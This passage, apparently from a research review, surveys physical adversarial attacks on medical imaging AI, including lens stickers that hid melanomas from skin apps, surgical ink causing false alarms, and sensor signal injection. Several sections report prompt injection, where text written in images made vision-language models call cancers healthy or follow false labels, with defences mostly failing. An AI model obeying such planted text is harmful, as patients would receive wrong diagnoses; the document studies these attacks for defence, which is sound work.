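| Poster covering the sign | YOLO | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers on the sign | YOLO | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster designed on YOLO | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

These results counter the claim that no such pattern was known. They also support the other half of the objection, that success against a classifier is little evidence of success against a detector, since the group had to design new patterns with a new loss. The drop outdoors, especially on the detector that the designers had not used, shows how much laboratory results can overstate an attack's effectiveness.

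The revised method also replaced the limit on the size of the perturbation with a penalty on rough patterns. A common penalty of this type is total variation. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, give it as

TV(p) = Σ √( (p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))² )

The formula compares each pixel with its neighbours below and to the right. In the ±4 checkerboard every neighbour differs by 8, so each pixel contributes √(64 + 64), or about 11.3. Inside the broad blob each pixel contributes 0.

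Leonenkova and colleagues tested the penalty against a commercial face-recognition camera whose model they could not inspect. Five volunteers held a phone displaying a patch near the mouth. The team expected smoothness to matter less on a screen than on paper, but the camera failed to identify the person in 56% of trials with the penalty and 48% without it. With so few people, this is weak evidence that smoothing helps. Patches from three earlier methods succeeded in 24–28% of trials.

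### Patches and patterns on the lens

The stop-sign patterns are each made for one object, but an adversarial patch can work beside many different objects if the attacker also averages over scenes and patch positions. *Extended Spatially Localized Perturbation GAN (eSLP-GAN) for Robust Adversarial Camouflage Patches* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2021) credits Brown's group with the first printable patch of this kind. One version, a small piece of paper, made a classifier output "toaster". The patch was easy to notice because its designers cared more about changing the model's output than about the patch's appearance.

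A pattern fixed to the lens appears in every picture the camera takes. Finlayson and colleagues imagined a dishonest eye doctor using one. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Li, Schmidt and Kolter built such a pattern from a few coloured dots on a transparent sheet.

A dot on the lens is far too close to be in focus, so it shows up as a large, faint smudge. Li and colleagues described the smudge with a blending formula:

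new pixel = (1 − α) × old pixel + α × colour of the dot

The number α is the dot's opacity, which is greatest at the centre and fades towards the edge. If α is 0.3, a pixel with a value of 120 under a dot with a value of 20 becomes 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20, or 90. An attacker can't get finer detail by printing ever smaller dots, because below a certain dot size the smudge stops shrinking and only becomes more transparent.

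This formula can describe many smudges that no real sticker would produce. To rule those out, the researchers photographed the same scene with and without a real printed dot, keeping the camera still, and adjusted the formula until its output matched the second photograph. They repeated this for 50 dots, then fixed the size, opacity and softness at the measured values. The attack could vary only the position of each dot and its colour, which had to be one of ten printable colours. A program tried every position on a grid with every colour, one dot at a time, and kept the combination that most often led the model to the chosen label.

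Without these limits, one digital pattern made the model label 83% of street signs as projectors, but the pattern was too opaque and its colours were too bright to print. With the limits in place, attacks on street signs produced the chosen label 33% of the time on average.

The physical stickers did better. The researchers filmed household objects and street signs through stickers of six dots and tested 1,000 frames for each of five pairs of object and wrong label. On average, the model gave the chosen wrong label in about 53% of frames and the right one in about 27%. The researchers did not report the model's accuracy on the same scenes through a clean lens, and frames from one video of one object look very similar. But random errors would rarely produce the chosen label, so the dots clearly steered the model towards it. The attack required full knowledge of the model. Wei and colleagues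 describe a related method that puts a coloured film between the lens and the object.

### What recent experiments add

Many recent attacks cover an entire object with a pattern so that they work from all sides. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports one of the broader physical successes. Its camouflage on a 1:18 scale toy car fooled three groups of vision models in 66–73% of tests across different angles, distances and surroundings. The groups included convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs. The rates were lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones. According to *AdvScene* (2026), the evaluation of physical patches remains limited, and a toy car is easier to cover and photograph than a real one.

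A second experiment with model vehicles is directly relevant to the checkerboard. In *Targeted Adversarial Camouflage Texture for Fooling Object Detectors via Native Supervision Redirection*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) designed one texture to make detectors report a person and another to make them report a bird. The person texture worked well in physical tests, producing the label "person" in 88.6% of cases with the best combination of angle and detector. The bird texture still disrupted detection of the vehicle, but was much less successful at producing the label "bird". Di and colleagues think that models recognise birds by finer details, which printing and photography remove. Their tests with artificially blurred textures fit this explanation. If they are right, an attacker can hide an object more easily than make a model mistake it for something the model recognises by fine detail.

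Even under fixed capture conditions, an attack's success on a digital file does not reliably predict its success after printing and scanning. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes tests in which researchers printed and scanned altered ballots. Attacks with an L2 or L∞ limit worked best on the digital files, but on the printed ballots, the best attack for three of the four models used an L1 limit, which caps the sum of all the changes. The patterns that printing and scanning preserved best were not the most successful.

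### Does standard medical equipment help the attacker?

Finlayson and colleagues thought that standardised positioning and exposure, as in a fixed X-ray protocol, help the attacker. A contact dermoscope, a magnifier with its own lamp that the clinician presses against the skin, also keeps the viewing distance nearly constant and blocks most of the room's light.

The results of Athalye and colleagues suggest the same. If a wider range of conditions requires a larger perturbation, a narrower range should allow a smaller, less noticeable one. This remains an inference for real instruments, because the physical tests used turtles, road signs and ballots, and none compared a standardised medical instrument with a freely held camera.

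Magnification should help the attacker too. If a dermoscope spreads 20 millimetres of skin over 2,000 pixels, a mark one millimetre wide is 100 pixels wide in the image, and a blur of three pixels will hardly weaken it.

Skin apps receive closely cropped pictures, because the user or the software frames a single mole. Lu and colleagues dismissed attacks on closely cropped road signs because no car receives such pictures, but that objection doesn't apply to skin apps. For these apps, results on classifiers may be a better guide to what could happen than results on detectors. A system that searches bowel video for polyps is closer to a road-sign detector, and probably harder to fool for the same reasons.

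Uniform conditions help only an attacker who knows what they are. A pattern designed for one dermoscope may not work on another with a different lamp, or on the same one when the clinician presses harder and stretches the skin. An attacker who is unsure of these details has to design for a wider range of conditions and loses much of the advantage.

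## Can marks on the skin or stickers on a lens change a diagnosis?

At least two research groups have tried physical attacks on models that diagnose skin conditions. Kügler and colleagues (2019) drew on volunteers' skin. Oda and Takemoto (2025, *Scientific Reports*) put printed stickers on the cameras of devices running skin cancer apps. The models made many more mistakes in both experiments. It is hard to tell how many of those mistakes the attacks caused, because these models often change their answers between two ordinary photographs of the same mole.

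### Dots and lines near a mole

In the drawing experiment, Kügler and colleagues photographed eight people's moles with and without dots and lines drawn nearby. They ran the 51 clean images and 111 marked ones through 25 neural networks. Accuracy was on average 30.8% lower on the marked images in relative terms, so a network that classified 80 of 100 clean images correctly would get about 55 of 100 marked ones right. Half of the predictions changed. Red dots did the most harm and dots from a black pen the least.

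A patient could draw marks like these at home without a printer or any knowledge of the model. But the experiment had only eight participants, and using 25 networks doesn't make up for that, because every network was tested on the same people's skin. If one person's moles were unusually easy to misread, all 25 results would shift together. The ranking of colours is even less certain, because the 111 marked images covered several kinds of mark. The paper is available as a submission, so its figures may not have gone through peer review.

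Kügler and colleagues found that half of the predictions changed, but they did not photograph the clean moles repeatedly to see how often predictions change when nobody draws anything. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, made that comparison with a different model, which told melanomas from harmless moles about as well as dermatologists did. The model estimated the probability of melanoma in each photograph and flagged anything above 20.9%, a threshold that made it as sensitive as the dermatologists.

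Young and colleagues had more than one photograph of each of 79 lesions in one of their test sets, and the model gave inconsistent answers for 24 of those lesions (30%). A small change in the model's estimate can change the answer if it crosses the threshold. For example, a mole that scores 19% in one photograph and 23% in the next gets two different answers with a threshold between those scores.

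That 30% is probably higher than Kügler and colleagues would have found by repeating their clean photographs. The repeated images came from routine clinical photography, which usually captures a lesion from several angles and at several magnifications, sometimes with a dermoscope and sometimes without. Even so, some of the predictions that changed in the drawing experiment would probably have changed without any ink.

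The drop in accuracy is better evidence, because random differences between photographs can change many predictions without lowering accuracy. Suppose a network is right about 80 of 100 moles, and 30 of its answers change when someone photographs the moles again. If the second set of photographs is no harder than the first, about 15 answers go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, so the network still gets about 80 right. A relative fall of 30.8% suggests that the marks made the images harder for the networks, although with so few participants the true size of the effect could be quite different.

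None of the lesions in the experiment was suspicious for melanoma, so the results can't show whether a drawn mark would make a model miss a cancer, which is what the attacker in the pharmacy wants.

### What surgical ink did to a certified network

An experiment on surgeons' ink comes closer to answering this, although it concerned ordinary clinical practice, not attacks. Surgeons often mark the skin with a dye called gentian violet. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested the dye's effect on a network trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images and allowed on the European market as a medical device.

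The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions with and without the ink. They then cropped the marked images by hand to leave mostly the lesion. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged by mistake (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| With ink, cropped to the lesion | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

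Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms, but the network still caught every melanoma. The AUC fell much less than the false alarms rose. This could happen if the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, so that most melanomas still ranked above most moles but far more moles crossed the threshold.

The training images are the likely cause. Doctors tend to mark lesions they plan to remove, so ink may have appeared more often beside melanomas than beside harmless moles, and the network could have learned to treat it as a sign of cancer. The paper suggests this as a possible explanation, and its heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influence a network's answer, linked the blue markings to the false alarms.

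*Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) reports that ISIC 2019, a widely used collection of skin images, still contains surgical ink, rulers, hair and dark corners. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues have published a version with masks that label the pixels each kind of artefact covers. A developer could use the masks to remove the ink before training, or to check whether a model reacts to it.

For some attackers, false alarms are the goal. The dishonest dermatologist imagined by Finlayson and colleagues wants an insurer's model to classify a harmless mole as needing removal. On the network in this experiment, ink marks that required no calculation raised the chance of a false alarm from about 16% to 54%. The dermatologist would also have an innocent explanation, because surgeons do draw on skin. A patient who wants a harmless mole removed at the insurer's expense could do the same.

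All the evidence from this experiment points towards false alarms, which don't help an attacker who wants a melanoma to pass as harmless. But 23 melanomas are too few to rule out an occasional miss, and other colours might have a different effect, since the network may have learned to respond to violet ink in particular.

The network made fewer mistakes on the cropped images than on the originals without ink, so something in the surrounding skin must have been causing errors even before anyone drew there. Cropping wouldn't remove a mark on the mole itself, and it isn't a reliable defense against a smudge that covers the whole picture.

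### Dots on the lens

Oda and Takemoto marked the camera with the same kind of out-of-focus dots as Li and colleagues' earlier stickers. They had no access to the models inside the apps. They trained their own models on a public set of 10,000 images of skin lesions, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *skin cancer detection apps shown vulnerable to camera sticker hacks study finds*.

Oda and Takemoto used these models as surrogates to design patterns of 25 dots. Each pattern was meant to work on many lesions. The surrogates included ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, and ViT-Base-16, a transformer that divides the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and learns how they relate.

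The researchers first used digital images to test whether a pattern designed to fool one model also fooled others. They then printed the patterns on transparent stickers, attached these to device cameras and photographed lesions shown on a monitor. They tested three apps, including DermoApp and SkiniveMD.

With a monitor, the researchers can show the camera exactly the same melanoma with and without the sticker, and no patient has to wait while they do it. But a screen gives off its own light, reproduces some colours poorly and has a pixel grid that a close-up camera may pick up. It also lacks the hairs, shiny patches and slight movement of a patient's skin. The apps may do worse on a monitor than on skin even without a sticker, and the sticker may work better on a monitor than it would in the pharmacy.

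DermoApp missed 33% of the melanomas with a clean lens and 83% with the sticker designed on ResNet-18. Its error rate on harmless moles hardly changed, from 8% to 6%.

Managed Healthcare Executive reported success rates of 50–80% on melanoma images across the apps but did not say how often the apps missed a melanoma through a clean lens. On DermoApp, the sticker increased the share of missed melanomas by 50 percentage points, not 83.

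A drop of 50 points is still very large. DermoApp caught 67% of melanomas through a clean lens and 17% through the sticker, so it lost at least three-quarters of those it had been catching. Its warnings also became less informative, because the app went from flagging melanomas about eight times as often as harmless moles (67% against 8%) to only about three times as often (17% against 6%).

Other apps may have very different baseline error rates. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* tested an app called SkinVision against histology, the examination of removed tissue under a microscope. The app flagged 83.3% of melanomas and wrongly flagged 40% of the other lesions. This test used different lesions, photographed on patients, so we can't compare the two apps directly.

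But an app that raises so many alarms may be harder to trick into missing a melanoma. Suppose a melanoma scores 0.6 and a sticker lowers this to 0.4. An app that flags everything above 0.5 will now miss it, but one that flags everything above 0.2 will still catch it. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms when there is no attack.

### Did the pattern matter?

Oda and Takemoto carefully designed their dots, but any sticker with faint smudges might have had much the same effect. The obvious check is to also try a sticker with 25 randomly placed dots, but their main text doesn't report doing this in the physical stage.

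There is a plausible way for a random sticker to hide melanomas. Li and colleagues' blending formula shows how. Take a dark lesion with a value of 80 on skin with a value of 180, so that they differ by 100, and let one smudge of opacity α and colour c cover both evenly. The new difference is

[(1 − α) × 180 + αc] − [(1 − α) × 80 + αc] = (1 − α) × 100

The dot's colour cancels out of the difference between lesion and skin, so at an opacity of 0.2 that difference shrinks from 100 to 80, whatever the dot's colour and whichever model it was designed to attack. If an app relies partly on how dark a lesion looks against the skin, the reduced contrast may lower its melanoma score. Real smudges are uneven, and a phone's software may restore some of the lost contrast, so this explanation of what happened remains a guess. Still, it is physically possible for a dot to have an effect without any clever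 design.

DermoApp's errors fit this guess. A sticker that lowers every melanoma score should produce many more missed melanomas and slightly fewer false alarms, and Oda and Takemoto found both. But a pattern designed to make melanomas look harmless would produce the same result, so we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

Comparing the patterns gives a better clue to whether their design matters. Patterns that transferred poorly to other models in digital tests did about as well as the rest once printed. The ViT-Base-16 pattern had an average success rate of at most 50% on other models, but its sticker reached 86% on DermoApp, slightly above the 83% of the ResNet-18 sticker. If the design matters, one would expect patterns that fool many models in digital tests to work better on an unknown app than those that transfer poorly.

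A general effect of stickers would explain this well. The model in DermoApp might also happen to resemble ViT-Base-16, though that explains the results for several patterns less convincingly. The physical tests may also have been too small to show which pattern was best.

Small samples are certainly a problem for SkiniveMD. Its success rate of 87.5% comes from 7 of 8 images. One common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, which for a share p of n cases runs between

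( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z equal to 1.96. For p = 0.875 and n = 8, this gives about 53% to 98%. If a sticker with random dots had fooled the app on 5 of the 8 images, its interval would have been about 31% to 86%, and nobody could have said with confidence that the designed pattern was better. With 100 images and similar rates, say 87 errors against 62, the intervals would be about 79–92% and 52–71%, which no longer overlap.

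So a convincing test needs more images and more kinds of sticker. Researchers would photograph each lesion several times through a clean lens, a clear film without dots, a film with random dots and a film with designed dots, in random order. The repeated clean photographs would show how much the app's answers vary without a sticker. Comparing its answers for random and designed dots would show the effect of the design.

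Whether the dots were cleverly designed matters a lot to an attacker, though not to a patient whose melanoma is missed. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, the attack needs no technical skill. That is true of attaching a finished sticker, but the people who made these stickers first had to train models and compute patterns. If random dots work equally well, no stage of the attack needs technical skill, and a dirty or damaged lens could cause the same mistakes by accident.

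*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack, tried outside medicine, that uses a small scratch on the camera lens or its protective cover. The paper argues that a scratch is stealthier than a printed sticker. Many phones already have scratches, so the owner would have little reason to suspect one more.

### Who could attach the sticker?

The phone's owner, or anyone left alone with the phone for a moment, could attach the sticker. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, a nearly invisible sticker may not attract attention because people often put transparent film on their phone cameras to protect them. Oda and Takemoto mention insurance fraud, sabotage by competitors and personal misuse as possible motives.

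The stickers may be better suited to sabotage than to fraud. Someone who wants an insurer to pay for an operation needs the model to detect disease, and the sticker made DermoApp detect less of it. A competitor could use missed melanomas to make an app look dangerous, but would need access to its users' phones.

Phones with several cameras are harder to attack because the attacker has to cover the one that the app will use, and some phones switch cameras automatically when they come close to an object.

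The apps that Oda and Takemoto tested are a small part of the market. Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* describes a review of apps available in Europe. The review's 2026 update identified 38 AI tools for detecting skin cancer. Scientific validation was limited, particularly for apps with AI. Developers who have barely tested an app on ordinary photographs are unlikely to have tested it with dots on the lens.

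No published replication of the sticker experiment seems to exist yet. Research on attacks against skin models has continued, but much of it uses only stored images. In *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025) found that three black-box methods reliably made models perform worse on skin image datasets. This supports the idea that an attack can succeed without knowledge of the model, but it doesn't test whether a printed pattern has more effect than a plain sticker.

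### Cameras for the eye, the bowel and wounds

Physical attacks on other cameras that photograph the body seem to have received even less attention. Finlayson and colleagues' patch on the lens of a fundus camera, which photographs the retina, was hypothetical, and no one appears to have published a physical version in 2025 or 2026.

Recent tests of retinal models include poor-quality images. *Quasi-multimodal-based pathophysiological feature learning for retinal disease diagnosis* (2026) used software to blur images slightly, imitating an out-of-focus camera or a cataract. The model's AUC for recognising several diseases fell only from 0.953 to 0.950, and its scores on a range of measures fell by 2.25% on average. This is reassuring about mild blur, but a sticker on the lens would add coloured smudges in fixed places, which an attacker would choose because they cause errors.

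A fundus camera might suit an attacker better than a phone. The patient's head rests against a support and the camera always photographs the retina through the pupil, so the view varies little between patients. But a smudge in the same place in every patient's image should make a technician suspicious, provided someone compares the images.

Images from endoscopes, the cameras that doctors guide through the bowel, are well known to mislead AI even without an attack. Nuñez, Vazquez and colleagues (2025), in *White Light Specular Reflection Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Polyp Detection*, report that detectors often mistake reflections of the endoscope's own white light for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. They add artificial reflections to the training images to make the examples harder and teach the detector to ignore reflections.

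Those mistakes are false alarms, and a doctor watching the video can usually see that a bright spot is a reflection. An attacker who wanted the detector to miss polyps would face more obstacles. Patients can't easily place a pattern inside their own bowel, and staff clean the endoscope between patients. A smudge on the lens would stay still while the bowel wall moved past it, which a doctor would probably notice within seconds. The detector would also have to miss the polyp in frame after frame, and the doctor might still spot it.

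When a model assesses photographs of a wound, the wound's size often matters as much as the label the model gives it. Suppose that an app works out the scale of each photograph from a 20-millimetre-wide sticker next to the wound. If somebody replaces the sticker with one that is 18 millimetres wide, the app will overestimate every length by about 11%, because 20/18 is about 1.11. It will overestimate the wound's area, which grows with the square of length, by about 23%. A wound that had shrunk by 15% since last week would then seem to have grown by about 5%. A nurse who checked only the model's outline of the wound would not notice the error, because the outline could still be perfectly accurate.

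## Can written words in view of the camera steer the model?

Oda and Takemoto had to train surrogate models to design their dots, but an attacker may need only a pen if the target is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Several research groups have made such models give wrong diagnoses by adding a few words to a medical image. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers used software to add the words to a stored file, so the attacks were digital. The best evidence for a physical attack comes from work on smart glasses, outside medicine.

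### Words as orders and words as evidence

An ordinary skin classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. If somebody writes "benign" beside a mole, the classifier receives the word as dark strokes, which may or may not affect its answer. A vision-language model turns the picture into lists of numbers and processes them together with the user's question. It was trained on many pictures that contain writing, so it can often read a label in a photograph, but it cannot reliably tell the user's words from words in the scene.

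Text can mislead the model in two ways. It may contain an instruction, such as to report an organ as healthy, which the model follows as if the user had typed it. Or it may make a false claim, such as a wrong diagnosis, which the model treats as evidence. Researchers call both prompt injection. Neither requires a surrogate model or an optimised pattern. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that text in an image has advantages over computed pixel changes for attacking large models and needs little computing power.

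The sticker experiment left open whether the design of the dots mattered. For words, there is a test of this. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, used software to add short false diagnoses to clinical photographs of skin. They then studied encoders, programs that turn pictures and phrases into vectors so that a picture and its description point in similar directions. Leaving out a correction for the general offset between image and text vectors, their measure is

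capture = cos(Δe, g(p)) − average over unrelated phrases c of cos(Δe, g(c))

Here Δe is the change in the picture's vector when the words are added, and g(p) is the vector for the words. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the words merely disturbed the picture, the change would point no more towards their meaning than towards an unrelated phrase, and the capture would be about 0. On one medical encoder, the capture was 0.37 for the false diagnoses. For marks of the same size, position and contrast but no diagnostic content, it was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. So the meaning of the words affected at least the encoder's output.

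### A false instruction in cancer images

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four general-purpose models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. They used three images each from liver CT, liver MRI, liver ultrasound, melanoma photography, endoscopy and microscope slides. They asked each model to describe each image, with and without an added instruction to name the organ but call it healthy. A physician judged whether the answer missed the cancer.

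| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

None of these words were physically present when the images were taken. The last column also combines results for words placed in the typed question, in the image itself, and in another image sent just before it. Words in the preceding image did less harm overall, so the table doesn't show the exact effect of words in the image alone.

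The group tried three defences: reminding the model to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and doing both. None of them worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder cut the share of successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second copy probably failed because it read the same words in the same image.

Every patient in this study had cancer, so it could not measure false alarms. *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* (Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) measured them with ten models and 600 brain MRI studies, again by embedding text in the images. When the text was a visible radiology report, every model reported a tumour in every tumour-free scan. Without the text, the median model correctly reported no tumour in 59% of those scans.

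### The writing already on pathology slides

Pathologists routinely write notes on glass slides before scanning them, such as the stage of a tumour or the number of lymph nodes that contain cancer. In *A pen mark is all you need*, by Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, five German pathology institutes each checked at least 100 randomly chosen cases for pen marks. On average, 18.1% of their slides had them, and two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text, so roughly one slide in eight had words that a model might read. In a public research collection, 11.6% of slides had pen marks. The study appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025, according to EKFZ for Digital Health, a research centre in Dresden.

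After this survey of physical marks, the researchers ran an experiment with digital ones. They added computer-made labels that looked handwritten to a blank area of 42 scanned slides. They then asked Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to judge the stage of a bowel cancer, count affected lymph nodes or identify a mutation in a thyroid cancer. Without labels, the models' average accuracy on the three tasks was 52%, 31% and 64%, respectively. With a false label, all three models got every case wrong. With a correct label, the two Claude models got every case right and GPT-4o got 84% right.

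A pathologist's note is usually correct, so relying on it is often sensible. To test weaker evidence, the group added the logo of an invented cancer centre to 30 other slides and asked the model where the tumour came from.

| Model | Correct, no logo | Correct, misleading logo | Correct, matching logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 30% | 9% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 7% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 0% | 100% |

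Telling the models to focus on the tissue and ignore labels and watermarks didn't help significantly. Across all the tasks with misleading text, GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 0%, and the largest gain was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, from 2.8% to 6.5%.

The models already read most of these slides poorly, which may have made them rely more on the text. According to heise online's *AI in medicine*, specially trained models are probably less prone to such errors. That is plausible for a model that reads tissue well, but medical training alone may not be enough. In Paul and colleagues' skin experiment, the two encoders trained on medical data responded more strongly to the false words than the general one did, although three encoders are too few to establish a pattern.

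This attack would be easy to carry out physically. Someone in the laboratory could write a false disease stage on the glass slide before it was scanned, and the pen marks would look ordinary.

### One word beside a mole

The attacker in the pharmacy would want to write "benign" next to the melanoma. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested something close to this on 52 dermoscopic images, half melanomas and half harmless moles. They tested the ordinary web versions of Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in April 2026. They used software to add one small word, the opposite of the true diagnosis, to a corner of each image, and no words were on or near anyone's skin.

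The models' answers were correct 58–62% of the time without the word and at most 2% of the time with it. The table uses the majority of three answers for each image, and its counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Melanomas missed (of 26), without and with "benign" | Harmless moles called malignant (of 26), without and with "malign" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 → 26 | 9 → 26 |
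| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 → 26 | 0 → 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 → at least 25 | 6 → at least 25 |

Gemini already missed 22 melanomas without any attack, so the word could hide only four more. But its false alarms rose from zero to 26, which shows how strong the effect can be.

Güler and colleagues call their design a worst case because the attacker knows each diagnosis and always chooses the opposite. Some attackers wouldn't need to know the diagnoses. For example, a dishonest dermatologist who wanted every mole approved for removal could put the same word beside all of them.

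Asking again would rarely have exposed the error, because the models repeated the same wrong answer about an altered image in 98–100% of cases. Their stated confidence was on average no lower than before. The study tested no defences. It found almost the same effect when the word was only in the file's metadata, information stored alongside the picture that an attacker could not change by writing in view of the camera.

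### From the file to the camera

Letters should survive a camera better than most computed patterns because their strokes are broad and dark, more like the blob than the checkerboard, which blur and rounding erased. They still have to be large enough to read after the software shrinks the picture.

Paul and colleagues found that their encoders began to respond strongly when the letters were 6–10 pixels high. In one example photograph, shrinking the whole picture left the letters 2.6 pixels high, but cropping to the mole before shrinking left them 9.1 pixels high. Cropping therefore helps an attacker who writes close to the lesion, but it can remove words at the edge of the frame.

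Cropping the picture first also made the error harder to spot. One part of the system looked up similar past photographs, and another, a vision-language model, gave the final answer. Both parts gave the same wrong answer in 55% of cases when the software cropped first, compared with 35% when it used the whole picture. A doctor who took their agreement as confirmation would therefore have been misled more often with cropping.

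The most detailed results for words physically in front of a camera come from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*. They printed false instructions, such as one to describe a path with stairs as flat, and placed them in indoor scenes. They took more than 200 photographs with smart glasses and gave them to 12 vision-language models.

The most vulnerable model, Qwen3-VL-235B, gave the attacker's answer in 67% of tests at a distance of one metre and 29% at two and a half metres. GPT-4o's rate fell from 26% to zero over the same range. Dim light and an oblique view made less difference than distance. In bright photographs taken within two metres, Qwen3-VL-235B gave the attacker's answer every time on three of the six task types. When the researchers blurred suspicious text before the model received the picture, those rates fell to 12–15%, so the words caused most of the errors.

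*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also tested ten models in digital and physical settings. Neither study involved medical images. But a clinician usually photographs a mole from much less than a metre away, which should make a label beside it easier to read than a sign across a room. Nobody seems to have published a test that compares photographs of the same lesions beside a blank label, a label with a neutral word and a label with a false diagnosis.

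### Would someone notice the words?

A nurse who saw "benign" written on a patient's arm would probably ask about it. The words would also be readable in the stored photograph, giving an investigator much clearer evidence than a few faint smudges would.

An attacker could make the words small or faint. In the oncology study, tiny and low-contrast text worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Low contrast weakened the attack on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of cancers with low-contrast text, fewer than without any attack, so it may not have read the words. Akbasli and colleagues used text that human reviewers could not perceive, and the median accuracy of the ten models they tested still fell from 69% to 43%. A warning in the prompt raised it only to 56%. But these were digital images, where software can set letters barely lighter than a black background.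 Ink, glare and camera noise could easily hide such a small difference from the model too.

Words that seem to belong in the picture are a more serious problem for a physical defence. Rulers, name stickers and slide labels all carry text, and staff have little reason to read each one closely. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) imitated such text by adding false words to surgical video files in the style of a device readout. On ten clips with visible bleeding, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 80% to 50%, as much as with a conspicuous overlay. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 100% to 93%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people watching the screen are not a sufficient safeguard, but they did not test how surgeons reacted to the text.

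If no person checks the picture, the words do not need to be hidden. But an attacker who submits the picture can type the words into the image file, so writing on a real object is mainly useful when someone else takes the photograph, and that person may notice the writing.

Software can also look for text. A detector that Paul and colleagues tested caught 83% of the altered skin photographs, at a setting meant to flag 5% of unaltered ones. Much of the writing on pathology slides is legitimate, so finding text there would not show tampering.

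### Do newer models do better?

Written words in view of the camera can steer the model, and newer or larger models are not consistently more resistant. In the surgical study, which covered 100 clips and eight kinds of task, false text shown throughout the video reduced Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 74% to 22%. The newer Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80% to 50% and sometimes warned that the text didn't match the video. But with the smart glasses, larger models were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they are better at reading small or distant text.

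Güler and colleagues tested the three newest models in any of these medical studies, and all three failed almost completely. This doesn't prove that they are worse than the models of 2024, because the studies used different images, questions and added words. A single false diagnosis may also be harder to resist than an instruction to hide a cancer. Training a model to refuse harmful instructions could help against that kind of instruction, but the word "benign" on a label doesn't instruct the model to do anything.

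## How can a medical sensor be made to report a false reading?

Signal injection makes a sensor report something that isn't there, such as a fever in a patient whose temperature is normal. By contrast, when somebody writes "benign" beside a mole, the camera records the word correctly. Between 2013 and 2022, researchers used signal injection on infusion pumps, heart implants, an infant incubator and pressure sensors for hospital isolation rooms. Most of these devices followed fixed rules rather than using machine learning, but a model connected to the same sensors would have received the same false readings.

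### From a temperature to a number

Infant incubators usually measure temperature with a thermistor, a component whose electrical resistance changes with temperature. A circuit turns the resistance into a small voltage. As in a camera, an amplifier and a filter then prepare the voltage for the converter.

Suppose the amplified voltage is 10 millivolts for every degree, so that 365 millivolts means 36.5°C. If interference adds 20 millivolts, the converter measures 385 and the software reads 38.5°C. In symbols, the converter receives

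v(t) = s(t) + m(t)

where s is the true signal and m is whatever the attacker adds. The software gets only the sum. A reading of 38.5°C could come from a feverish baby and no interference, or from a healthy baby and 20 extra millivolts, and no calculation on that number alone can tell which. Software can compare the reading with another sensor, or reject a temperature that jumps by five degrees in a second. But a false reading that changes slowly and stays within a normal range will pass a check of the second kind.

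Attackers target the circuit before the converter because the signals there are so small. The heart's signal at the skin is only about one millivolt (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, *Ghost Talk*, 2013), while a 0 and a 1 in a digital circuit typically differ by around a volt or more. Interference of a few millivolts could therefore overwhelm the heart's signal, but it would be too weak to change a digital bit.

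### Light that hides the drops

The simplest way to deceive a sensor is to supply more of what it measures. An infrared detector responds to infrared light from any source. In *This Ain't Your Dose* (2016), Park, Son and colleagues exploited this in two commercial infusion pumps, which push medicine into a patient's vein at a set rate.

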